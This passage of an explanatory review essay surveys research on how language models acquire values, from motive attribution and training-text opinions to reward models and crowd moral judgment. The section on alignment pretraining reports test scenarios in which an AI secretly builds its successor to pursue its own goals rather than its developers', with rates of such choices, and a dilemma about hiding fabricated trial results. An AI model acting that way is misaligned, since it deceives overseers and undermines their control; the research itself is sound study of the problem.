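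When asked for the average, GPT-4 also gave the right answer, about 45, in every version. The shift persisted when the prompt said the number should follow the distribution, and even when the prompt warned against picking figures higher than were likely.

GPT-4's answers fell by 8.5 hours when less was better but rose by only 1.7 hours when more was better. If value falls steadily as hours rise, the human formula lowers the mean of a bell curve by the rate of the fall times the variance. The 8.5-hour drop then implies a rate of 8.5/15², or about 0.038 per hour. At that rate, any amount is about 1.5 times as likely, relative to its frequency, as one ten hours higher. The 1.7-hour rise implies a factor of only 1.08 in favor of the higher amount. Perhaps a warning of serious risks affects answers more than a promise of benefits, but that wouldn't explain the two Mistral models' results. Their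 answers rose by about 9 hours when more was better and did not fall when less was better, and in the latter case Mixtral's rose by a statistically significant amount.

Sivaprasad and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Bear and Knobe that did not involve estimating amounts. GPT-4 read six descriptions of each of eight things, such as teachers, dogs and vacations, and rated how average, how ideal and how good an example each one was. For 39 of 46 descriptions, the example rating differed from the average rating in the direction of the ideal rating. A two-month tour of Europe by limousine scored 0 out of 7 for being average but 5.5 as an example of a vacation. The example rating could also be lower than the average rating. A teacher who often makes up answers scored 3.5 for being average but 1.5 as an example of a teacher. However, part of the example rating came from the phrase "good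 example", which invites a judgment of quality.

### Why a doctor reported a colleague

A model can learn facts about people's habits from its training text, but it has more freedom to interpret their motives charitably. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. The physician either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Five models and two groups of people (125 and 742 participants) rated the physician's character and motives on six-point scales.

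The models mostly ranked the physician's choices as people did, placing reporting above silence, but they differed about why someone would report. The table shows how much each rating changed between a physician who stayed silent and one who reported. The human ratings come from the smaller group.

| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
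| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Concern for others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wish to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

When a physician reported, people rated the physician as more dutiful and somewhat more spiteful, but no more helpful. Every model rated the same physician as more helpful. Across all conditions, the models' ratings averaged 1.13 points higher than people's for concern for others, 0.91 lower for self-interest and 1.07 lower for a wish to harm. In four of the five models, a suspicion of spite also lowered the character rating less than it did for people. That comparison is less certain because the models' ratings bunched near the top of the scale.

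In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) found a similar profile in Google's Gemma 4 12B and in four recent Claude models. But Gemma rated motives more generously than people did only for the person who had done the right thing. It rated a physician who stayed silent lower than people did on every motive, including duty and concern for others. This looks more like a tendency to link good acts with good motives than a high opinion of people in general.

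### What the model represents and what it reports

A low rating for malice could mean that the model sees little malice or that it has learned not to mention it. Wu and Shi tried to tell these apart by comparing Gemma's ratings with its internal activity:

1. They wrote 70 everyday events in four versions each, which differed only in the sentence that gave the person's motive.
2. They recorded the model's internal activity as it read these texts and fitted a linear probe for each motive. A probe is a weighted sum of the activity that is high when the text states the motive and low when it doesn't.
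3. They gave the model the whistleblower story and a statement to rate, such as that the doctor "wanted to harm others".
4. At the point where the model was about to produce its rating, they read the probe and the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6, whose weighted average is the rating.
5. They put both readings on one scale, with 1 for texts that state the motive and 0 for texts that state an opposing one.

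A rating above the internal reading would suggest exaggeration, and a rating below it would suggest suppression.

| Motive | Reported to clinic: internal | Reported to clinic: rating | Reported to authorities: internal | Reported to authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
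| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The model's ratings for self-interest and a wish to harm were about equal to the internal readings, and both were close to zero, so the ratings don't seem to leave out a suspicion that the model represents internally. Its ratings for duty and concern for others were far above the internal readings. Wu and Shi conclude that malice is largely missing from the internal representation and that the model adds virtue when it reports motives.

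The malice result is fairly convincing because the probe responded when it should have. Adding a sentence that gave the doctor a grudge raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. The self-interest probe did worse. When the doctor and his colleague were rivals for a position, the rating for self-interest rose by 0.50 but the internal reading rose by only 0.03, so the probe apparently missed something that influenced the answer. If the concern probe has the same weakness, the model may represent more concern than it appears to, and exaggerate less than it appears to.

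The evidence of exaggeration is stronger for duty because it doesn't rest on the probe alone. The model rated the whistleblower as more dutiful than people in texts that explicitly gave duty as the motive. Even this rating might be partly reasonable, since reporting fraud is more serious than most everyday events.

Wu and Shi also changed the model's internal activity directly. They took the difference between its average activity for texts with one motive and for texts with the opposite motive, then added a multiple of that difference. A large enough push toward malice raised the model's malice rating to the human level. The duty rating hardly moved until the push away from duty was strong, and then it fell well below people's. No single adjustment reproduced the whole pattern of human ratings. Wu and Shi point out that a developer could correct exaggerated virtue by adjusting the model's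 answers, but that this wouldn't add suspicion the model lacked.

### Malice in the model's own words

Wu and Shi also tested whether Gemma would mention malice without being asked to rate it. They used a similar story about an insurance employee whose colleagues had misled customers. Earlier researchers had asked 201 people to explain the employee's behavior in their own words. Depending on what the employee did, 8.5% to 16.3% of them mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Gemma did so in 0 to 1% of its 100 completions for each condition.

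When the story included a grudge, the share rose to between 55% and 93%. The model can evidently attribute malice when the story gives a motive for it, even though some assistants were poor at playing malicious survey respondents.

Much of this difference could arise because the model gives the most common human answer rather than an idealized one. Only a minority of people mention malice, so a model that always gave the most common motive would never mention it. The same tendency would explain why Gemma attributed silence to self-interest, an unflattering motive, in every completion, compared with 81% of people. But it can't explain the emphasis on kindness. When the employee reported the problem within the company, people mentioned duty most often (72–74%, against 49% for concern for others), so a modal model would have chosen duty. Gemma mentioned concern for others in 87% of its completions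 and duty in 35%.

### Where the charity might come from

Wu and Shi ran Gemma's base model on the same story, but its ratings for texts that stated a motive and texts that stated the opposite were only about half a point apart, compared with more than two points for the post-trained model. Because the base model barely distinguished the texts, comparing the two models' ratings was uninformative. The base model's internal reading for malice was no higher than the post-trained model's. The evidence is thin, but it gives no support to the idea that post-training removed malice.

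Reporting bias in the training text would, if anything, seem to push models toward attributing malice, since news and fiction focus on wrongdoing. Whistleblowers may be an exception if most writing about them is admiring. A story about a less celebrated good deed would help to test this guess.

Wu and Shi compare the pattern to a finding by Ryan Liu and colleagues in 2024 that language models assume people are more rational than they are. When models predicted how people would choose between gambles, their predictions followed expected value, the average payout, more closely than people's real choices did. For example, many people would take a certain $40 over a coin toss for $100, although the toss pays $50 on average. (Expected value is a narrow standard of rationality, and the cautious choice may be perfectly sensible.)

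When people interpret one another's choices, they also tend to assume that others act rationally, and the models' interpretations closely matched theirs. A model could therefore learn an idealized picture of people from the way people explain each other's behavior, without any reward for being charitable. This explanation fits the whistleblower case less well, because the people in those studies were also explaining someone else's behavior and were more suspicious than the models.

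## Whether changing the training text changes the values

If a model reproduces the proportions of opinions in its training text, its answers should match the text rather than the public where the two differ. Testing this requires measuring the opinions in the training text, which few developers publish. Researchers with access to such text have looked for correlations between the opinions in it and models' answers, and some have trained models on altered text to see whether the models' values change.

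### Court cases in the text and in the polls

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compared the opinions of language models with those in training text and those of the public on 32 Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. At least 1,500 Americans had said whether they agreed with the Court in each case. Eight post-trained models answered the same questions 30 times each. To measure opinion in five public corpora, the researchers searched for documents containing keywords for each case, including the names of the parties. Llama 3 70B then rated each document's support for the decision from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

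The text and public opinion sometimes differed sharply. About 79% of respondents agreed with the Court that execution by lethal injection is constitutional. But in Dolma, the corpus behind the OLMo models, documents about the case had an average rating of 2.25, which indicates overall opposition.

Only the two OLMo models had trained on exactly the corpus the researchers examined, Dolma. Across the 32 cases, their answers correlated with Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57. Neither model's answers correlated significantly with the public's, meaning that both coefficients were below about 0.35, the threshold for 32 cases. A test for comparing correlations confirmed that both models' answers correlated more strongly with Dolma than with the public's answers.

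The evidence from other models is weaker. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, an approximation of its training text, and at 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could easily be due to chance. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the public. BLOOMZ, which learned from many languages, matched none of the English corpora. GPT-4o was closer to three of the corpora than to people, although OpenAI doesn't disclose what it trained on. Those three corpora contain similar opinions, so a model can match one of them without having learned from it.

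The study also searched for documents by the parties' names, which probably finds journalists and lawyers more often than ordinary people writing about the death penalty. Ten of the 32 poll questions date from 2010, and public opinion may have changed since then. Llama 3 70B, which rated the documents, was also one of the eight models compared with them. Its ratings correlated with a human annotator's at 0.68. If its ratings of ambiguous documents leaned toward its own opinions, the study would overstate how closely the text matches Llama and any model that shares those opinions.

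### Left-leaning text and left-leaning models

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied broader political issues. They took samples of about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from six training sets and had language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4% of the pre-training documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents had a clear leaning. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents ranged from 1.66 to 6.29.

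Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, labelled whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as expanded social welfare and restrictive migration. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the text's stance is (S − O)/(S + O), which runs from −1 to 1. The researchers measured the models' stances on the same policies with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. The table gives the correlation between text and model stances across the eight policies.

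| Training text | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (pre-training) | 1.8 | OLMo 3, base | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 (end of pre-training) | 1.7 | OLMo 3, base | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb (pre-training) | 2.3 | Falcon 2, base | 0.88 |
| The Pile (pre-training) | 2.6 | Pythia, base | 0.66 |
| Example answers (post-training) | 6.3 | OLMo 3 after this stage | 0.96 |
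| Preferences (post-training) | 4.5 | OLMo 3 after this stage, and the finished assistant | 0.93 for both |

The average correlation is 0.88, but eight points are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Falcon 2's correlation is also 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's correlation isn't statistically significant.

The choice of policies also makes a high correlation likely. Four are left-leaning, such as expanded welfare, and four are right-leaning, such as restrictive migration. Suppose a text and a model both lean left by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between policies, and the text's variation is unrelated to the model's. Because both support the left-leaning policies and oppose the right-leaning ones, the correlation is still about 0.86 (0.5²/(0.5² + 0.2²)). The result may therefore show little more than that both lean left.

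It also doesn't show that a model's own corpus matters. The pre-training corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon 2 would probably correlate almost as strongly with a corpus it wasn't trained on as with its own. Ceron and colleagues describe their correlations as associative rather than causal.

Machine labelling adds uncertainty. In a test on news articles, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. Two human annotators also agreed only moderately about some policies. The study didn't survey the public, so it can't show whether the text is further left than the public is.

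Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the OLMo models' opinions and their post-training text, whereas Ceron and colleagues found some of their highest correlations there. The first result is weak evidence against a relationship, because one of the post-training sets had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 court cases and the other for only 10. Broad policies are much easier to find in post-training data. OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions, so post-training seems mostly to have strengthened that leaning.

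### Documents about good and bad AI

Experiments can show what effect the training text has because they change it and keep everything else the same. Early experiments mostly removed text. Longpre and colleagues found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) that filtering out toxic documents made models less likely to write toxic passages but worse at recognizing toxicity.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about AI in the training text affects how a model behaves when told that it is an AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One version of the corpus omitted documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human intelligences, about 9% of the text. Other versions added invented articles, stories and research papers, about 1% of the text, in which AI systems made either good or bad decisions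 in high-stakes situations.

The researchers tested each model on 4,174 questions with two options. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the AI's own goals. The added text included documents the researchers had written about the situations in 2,671 of the questions. They left the situations in the other 1,503 out of the text to test whether the effects generalized. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The researchers gave the post-trained models a prompt that described them as AI assistants.

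| Training text | Matching questions, base | Matching questions, post-trained | New questions, base | New questions, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 41% | 40% | 39% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 22% | 26% |
| Bad AI added | 51% | 27% | 40% | 19% |
| Good AI added | 9% | 12% | 6% | 10% |
| Writing about AI removed, good AI added | 4% | 11% | 4% | 9% |

Ordinary writing about AI made the models behave worse, presumably because so much of it is about machines that deceive or attack people. Training text therefore doesn't always idealize its characters. Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and doing both helped only slightly more than adding good ones alone. After post-training, filtering out the bad examples added a benefit of about one percentage point. With no system prompt, the filtered model did slightly worse on the matching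 questions (16% against 13%).

If the model copies the proportions in its training text, that can explain how 1% of the text had such a large effect. The added documents were a small part of the corpus but probably a large part of what it contained about these situations. If the ordinary text had a quarter as much on the subject as the added documents, and showed the AI behaving badly in 45% of it, adding only good examples would reduce the share of bad behavior to 9%, the same drop as in the base model's answers.

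But the same calculation predicts that adding only bad examples would raise the rate to 89%, when the observed rate was 51%. On new questions, the bad examples had no effect on the base model. The models were evidently not just reproducing how often AI systems behave badly in text on the subject.

After post-training, the model that had read about bad AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behavior early may make it easier for post-training to target. But when they added the bad examples only in a final stage of one billion tokens, the base model chose the bad option on 74% of the matching questions, and the post-trained model on 48%. When they added good examples at that stage, the rates were 1% and 14%.

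Adding fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than adding documents about the tested situations. Stories contain a lot of scenery and plot, and the situations in them were less similar to the test. This result counts against the idea that an assistant's good character comes from flattering portrayals in novels, at least for small models and AI characters.

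The change in values also seems to have been narrow. The base models' scores on the Big Five personality traits hardly differed. When the researchers later trained the models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all four main versions became broadly malicious, including the one trained earlier on text about good AI.

Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the researchers trained only one for each condition, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Their post-training examples also dealt mainly with dangerous requests from users rather than situations where an AI might misbehave without being asked. More relevant examples might have removed more of the differences. Still, the fall from 40% to 6% on questions that the added documents didn't cover is strong evidence that training text can change how a model chooses.

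### Adding a narrator with values

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes an experiment that added a narrator to the training text. A language model read about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus and added a comment to each, writing as a narrator whose values came from a written constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens, and half of the documents they accompanied were harmful. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models with the comments throughout pre-training, only near its end, at both times or not at all. They also trained one model without the harmful documents.

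The researchers then gave all the models the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant answered as the narrator. Afterwards, they ranked 16 values by the models' choices in dilemmas, using the same kind of Elo rating as *Mind the Gap*. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available.

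Models trained on the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest. All the others ranked learning and creativity highest, including the model given the comments only near the end of training and the one trained without harmful documents. The models with early and late comments were trained on the same tokens, so the order of training seems to have made the difference. The model with early comments also chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one with late comments and 18 points less often than the one with no comments.

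These values appeared in the dilemmas only if the post-training conversations matched the narrator's style and values. Most of the benefit disappeared with ordinary assistant answers, which fits the persona selection model. In another test, the researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate on average, while a model without the comments never did.

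The narrator's use of the first person also mattered. Third-person comments had little effect on how well smaller models followed the constitution. Changing an assistant's values may therefore require text in which a character expresses the new values, rather than text that only reports them.

Tice and colleagues got good results from late additions, which conflicts with the finding that timing matters. This is perhaps because their documents described the kinds of choices in the test, whereas the narrator commented on unrelated web pages and the model had to apply the values to new situations. That explanation is a guess, and the early advantage needs replication. Among models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, all versions had similar priorities, and the early version did only about four points better than the late one on risky choices. The effect may grow with scale,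 as the researchers think, but they ran each condition only once at each scale.

The developers chose the constitution, so the experiment shows that they can put their own ideal into the training text, but not that ordinary text contains that ideal.

### Compassion that faded

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to add a value that developers rarely train for. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 invented documents in which institutions and AI systems treated animal welfare as part of good decision-making. For comparison, they trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both copies answered 26 questions about animals, and a language model judged whether the answers showed qualities such as concern for severe harm and caution about unfamiliar species.

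The researchers repeated the test after training both copies on ordinary questions and answers that had nothing to do with animals.

| Unrelated examples seen afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The advantage of training on documents had disappeared after 5,000 unrelated examples. This was partly because the copy trained on answers improved, which the researchers attribute to differences in format between its animal examples and the later ones. The documents may also have worked better at first because they contained much more text, with 5.12 million tokens compared to 0.19 million for the answers.

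The judge is another concern, because nobody had checked its ratings against those of human experts. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also wrote the documents. Documents that two other models wrote from the same template led to scores eight or nine points lower. Brazilek and Tidmarsh take this as a sign that Gemini writes better training data, but the judge may prefer answers that sound like its own.

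One result suggests that the model learned something more general from the documents. They never mentioned compassion for people, but the model trained on them became more compassionate toward people than a copy trained on documents about urban density. The difference remained after further training.

Tice and colleagues found much more durable effects. They trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of unrelated questions and programming examples, and the rates of bad choices stayed about the same. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the difference, since they added their documents to a model that had already been trained as an assistant. The amount of text could also explain it, because Tice and colleagues added about a thousand times as much.

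### Preferences inherited by the reward

Pre-training can also influence an assistant through the reward model, which imitates human raters to score answers during post-training. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which already has preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether those preferences remain after the language model is trained as a reward model.

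Researchers examined ten open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "success", while Gemma-based models gave them to words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer had trained both a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same human preferences, yet the Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based one "Love".

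The base models had the same difference in their word probabilities. To test whether training on human preferences could remove it, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data. With 77,000 comparisons between answers, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to remove most of it, and even then reward models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two.

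When an assistant and its reward model share a base model, the base model's preferences can therefore count twice. Suppose the base model answers "freedom" 60% of the time and "love" 40%, and raters have no preference between them. If the reward model has no preference either, the assistant keeps these proportions. But if the reward model inherits a slight preference for "freedom" and scores it 0.2 points higher, then with β = 0.5 the odds of "freedom" rise by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, and the assistant gives that answer 69% of the time.

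This is good evidence that values pass from a language model to a reward model. It is weaker evidence that the training text shapes those values, because Llama and Gemma also differ in design and training method, and the researchers didn't change either model's training text. One-word answers may also exaggerate a difference that would matter less in a page of advice.

### If developers stopped filtering

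In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether developers with enough computing power need quality filters. They took 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl pages and made five filtered versions. The mildest filter kept half of the text and the strictest about 2%. They then trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time, often repeating the same text many times.

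Small models predicted other collections of text best when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on unfiltered text. Adding pages with their words in random order harmed the smallest model but eventually helped a larger one, perhaps because such pages still show which words occur together.

Mohri and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of learning. Suppose the text contains several tasks that a learner can tell apart from their inputs. A learner with room for only r independent patterns has an excess error of

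σ²_{r+1} + σ²_{r+2} + …,

where σ_j measures the importance of the jth strongest pattern. The excess is zero once there is room for all of them. A small model has to let bad text interfere with good text, while a large one can learn both separately.

For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that unfiltered text would beat a standard filtered version once training used about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. Filters will probably remain useful for some time, though the forecast extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

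The study measured prediction and performance on standard tests, not values, and it included no post-training. But if developers stopped filtering, the training text would include more people's writing. Without the expertise filter that Wettig and colleagues audited, for example, a mother's page would be as likely to stay in the text as a postdoctoral fellow's. The text would also include many more languages, since the English filter alone removed 72% of the sample.

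However, the text-weighted population would be broader but still not representative, because advertisers and others who fill the web with repetitive pages would also gain influence, and people who publish nothing would still have none.

It is also unclear how much an assistant's values would change. If large models can distinguish between kinds of text, they could learn what the people whose writing was added think without giving those opinions when asked for advice. Unfiltered text might then make a model better at estimating or emulating people's values while its own answers stayed the same. A developer could test this by training one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then giving both the same post-training and the same opinion survey.

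### Giving each writer equal weight

None of these experiments changed how much each writer counts. The most direct way to change that would be to divide the training penalty on each document by the number of words its author contributed. In the invented community where ten people wrote 80% of the text, this would reduce view A's weight from 70% to 35%, the share of people who hold it. A base model trained this way should then give A about half as often.

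Researchers could try this with a forum, because usernames identify most of the authors and the members could be surveyed about what they think. If the base model's answers moved closer to the members' survey answers but the assistant's did not, that would suggest that post-training matters more than who wrote the text.

Equal weights would also create problems. Based on figures from Machado and colleagues, the half of Reddit's monthly commenters who write only once produce at most about 7% of the comments, but equal weights would give them half the influence. A person's only comment may be a joke or a complaint about the moderators, which reveals little about the commenter's values. A model might also memorize comments that carry so much weight. Researchers could reduce both problems by combining several months of comments or by limiting how much any one author counts.

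The experiments also don't show whether ordinary text idealizes people. Tice and colleagues changed the training text about AI, and the other researchers added values they chose themselves. None of them varied the proportion of advice to honest accounts of what people did. If models get idealized moral beliefs from advice, a base model trained on less of it should recommend courage less often, and describe keeping quiet more often, when someone asks about a dishonest colleague.

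## Whether a crowd's moral judgment is better than its members'

A language model that learns from the writing of millions of people might make better moral judgments than most of them do, because every writer has moral blind spots but different writers have different ones. The model could then get idealized values by pooling ordinary ones, without a developer choosing an ideal. Pooling works for many factual questions, but whether it works for moral questions depends on how people's errors are related and on what counts as an error.

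### Where pooling works

At a county fair, about 800 people competed to guess the weight of an ox. The statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the median guess was 1,207 pounds, within 1% of the true weight. Many guesses were much too high or too low, but these errors largely cancelled out.

In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) checked how common this is by putting 1,000 questions on 50 subjects to nearly 2,000 people. They took the median or the most popular answer as the crowd's. On single questions, the crowd's answer was better than about 65% of individual answers on average. Over all 20 questions on a subject, the crowd did better than about 85% of individuals, because even the best of them occasionally did badly.

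The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics for yes-or-no questions in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of judges vote, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n.

| Chance that each judge is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
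|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

As a group of judges grows, its majority verdict becomes almost certain to be right if each judge is even slightly better than a coin toss, and almost certain to be wrong if each is slightly worse. The same applies to a language model at a temperature near zero, because it in effect takes a majority vote of its sources.

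### Errors that people share

The judges in the table make their errors independently. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of r, and each judge's errors have variance σ², the average of n judgments has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent judges it would be σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

so m is the number of independent judges that the crowd is worth. With r = 0.1, a crowd of 101 counts as about nine, and a crowd of a million as just under ten. No crowd, however large, can count as more than 1/r. The formula is exact for averages and a rough guide for votes. A majority of nine independent judges who are each right 60% of the time is right about 73% of the time, compared with 98% for 101.

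Correlated errors severely limit what a larger corpus can do. Allowing for how unevenly they wrote, Community Notes writers were equivalent to 1,140 equal contributors. If their errors also had a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to only about ten independent judges.

None of the audits of training text measured this correlation, but it is unlikely to be zero. People in one country read the same newspapers, grow up under the same laws and read one another's writing. When Simoiu and colleagues showed participants the crowd's answer so far, the crowd did worse than when people answered alone. Simoiu and colleagues also cite an experiment on a Reddit-like website in which showing people earlier ratings led to herding. Forum members can usually see what others think before they write, so their comments are less independent than guesses of an ox's weight.

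Averaging doesn't reduce errors that people tend to make in the same direction. Suppose people rate how serious a wrong is on a scale from 0 to 10, and their ratings are 2 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 2. One person's expected squared error is 2² + 2² = 8. Averaging an unlimited number of independent ratings removes the second term, which comes from differences between people, but leaves the first, so the typical error falls only from 2.8 points to 2. Any two large samples of these people would also give nearly the same wrong answer.

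### What a correct moral answer could be

Galton could check the crowd's answer by weighing the ox. Moral questions have no comparable test, and philosophers disagree about whether they have correct answers.

In a thesis chapter written with Sofia Bonicalzi, Keshmirian distinguishes intellective tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, from judgmental ones, such as choosing the winner of a beauty contest. Moral questions resemble both. People in a moral argument give reasons and cite facts, such as evidence that animals suffer, which would be pointless if they were arguing about whether apples taste better than pineapples. But when they still disagree, they have no agreed method for settling the question.

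Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, Condorcet's theorem applies as it stands, and pooling judgments helps whenever people are more often right than wrong. People seem likely to meet that condition for many everyday wrongs, where the harm is easy to see and most judges have nothing to gain by ignoring it. But we can't tell from the votes whether they meet it on a particular question, because a large crowd splits about 60/40 whether each member has a 60% or a 40% chance of being right. A realist therefore needs some other reason to trust the majority, such as evidence that its members understand the facts and don't gain from their opinion.

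Realists have historical reasons to be cautious about trusting a crowd's moral judgment. Keshmirian and Bonicalzi note that the idea of equal rights for all humans gained support in the West only after the French Revolution, and that widespread concern for animals also came late. If these changes were improvements, a poll taken before them would have given the wrong answer, and polling more people would have made that wrong answer more likely.

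Others take the correct answer to be the one people would agree on after informed reflection. Haste and misinformation probably mislead different people in different ways, so pooling their judgments could cancel out some of the errors. Researchers could partly test this by polling people before and after they study the facts and deliberate. Pooling would have helped if the initial majority answer predicted people's later answers better than a typical individual's initial answer did. But people might never agree, even after reflection. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that reasonable people can reasonably disagree about a moral question, and that it often has no single correct answer.

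A third group denies that there are moral facts. On one version of this view, calling an act wrong expresses disapproval of the act rather than reporting a fact about it. Pooling then cannot make moral judgments more accurate, but a majority vote can still be a fair way to settle a dispute that people can't resolve by argument. Pooling can also correct factual errors that people's attitudes depend on, for example if someone opposes a medical treatment because of a false belief about its side effects. But a model with pooled attitudes would be more representative, not more morally accurate, than one with a single person's attitudes.

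### The dispute over Delphi

These questions became practical in 2021, when Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a model that gave moral verdicts on situations users described. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei report in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* that Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains about 1.7 million judgments by crowd workers.

Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that averaging people's verdicts doesn't give the result any moral authority. Delphi's developers replied that their work was descriptive. They presented the Norm Bank as a record of what its contributors thought, not as a standard for how people should behave.

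The reply is a good defense of the data but a weaker one of the model. Someone who gets the answer "This is rude" from a computer may reasonably take it as the moral judgment it is, rather than as a description of what most annotators think, which a survey could show to be false. A system that reported the share of people who disapproved would fit the developers' stated aim better, and recent models can estimate such shares fairly well.

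The objection also has limits, because an average can be evidence even if it has no authority. If thousands of people with nothing at stake condemn an act, a moral realist has some reason to think it wrong, and so does someone who thinks morality is what people would agree on after reflection.

Learning from an expert doesn't avoid the problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, the ethicist rated how strongly the possible responses bore on four duties, such as doing no harm, and said which response was right. The program looked for a rule that would explain all the choices. Medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole ethical frameworks, and the program couldn't learn from two who disagreed, so somebody would still have to decide which ethicist to copy.

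### What happens when people decide together

The theorems concern people who judge separately. In a discussion, people can correct one another's factual mistakes and hear arguments they hadn't thought of, so groups might improve on the average of their members. Keshmirian's thesis cites a 1982 study in which groups showed more advanced moral reasoning than individuals, but it also cites studies that found people lie more and give less when they act in groups.

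In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) studied two live audiences of 3,288 and 582 people. Participants rated the acceptability of four controversial actions from 0 to 10, including an abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy, and said how confident they were. They then discussed each action in groups of three for up to two minutes and wrote down a shared rating if all three could accept one. Finally, everyone gave a private rating again.

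Between 34% and 56% of the initial ratings were at one end of the scale. Groups were more likely to agree if the member with the middle rating was confident and the other two were not. The middle member also had the most influence on the shared rating, more than a simple or confidence-weighted average would have given them. Navajas and colleagues conclude that these confident moderates mediated the groups' agreement.

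Mediation doesn't always produce a moderate result. In a group with ratings of 0, 9 and 10, the average is 6.3 but the median is 9. The group's average opinion became more extreme in 41.1% of the debates and less extreme in 42.5%, although the moderating shifts were somewhat larger. A moderate answer also isn't necessarily a better one. In an eighteenth-century debate about slavery, a confident moderate might have proposed regulating it rather than abolishing it.

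*Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022) examines a different kind of shift, using stories in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. In one, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany, but ignores it to save a trade deal that will create 10,000 jobs. Utilitarians judge acts by their overall consequences, so they are more likely to approve of such acts.

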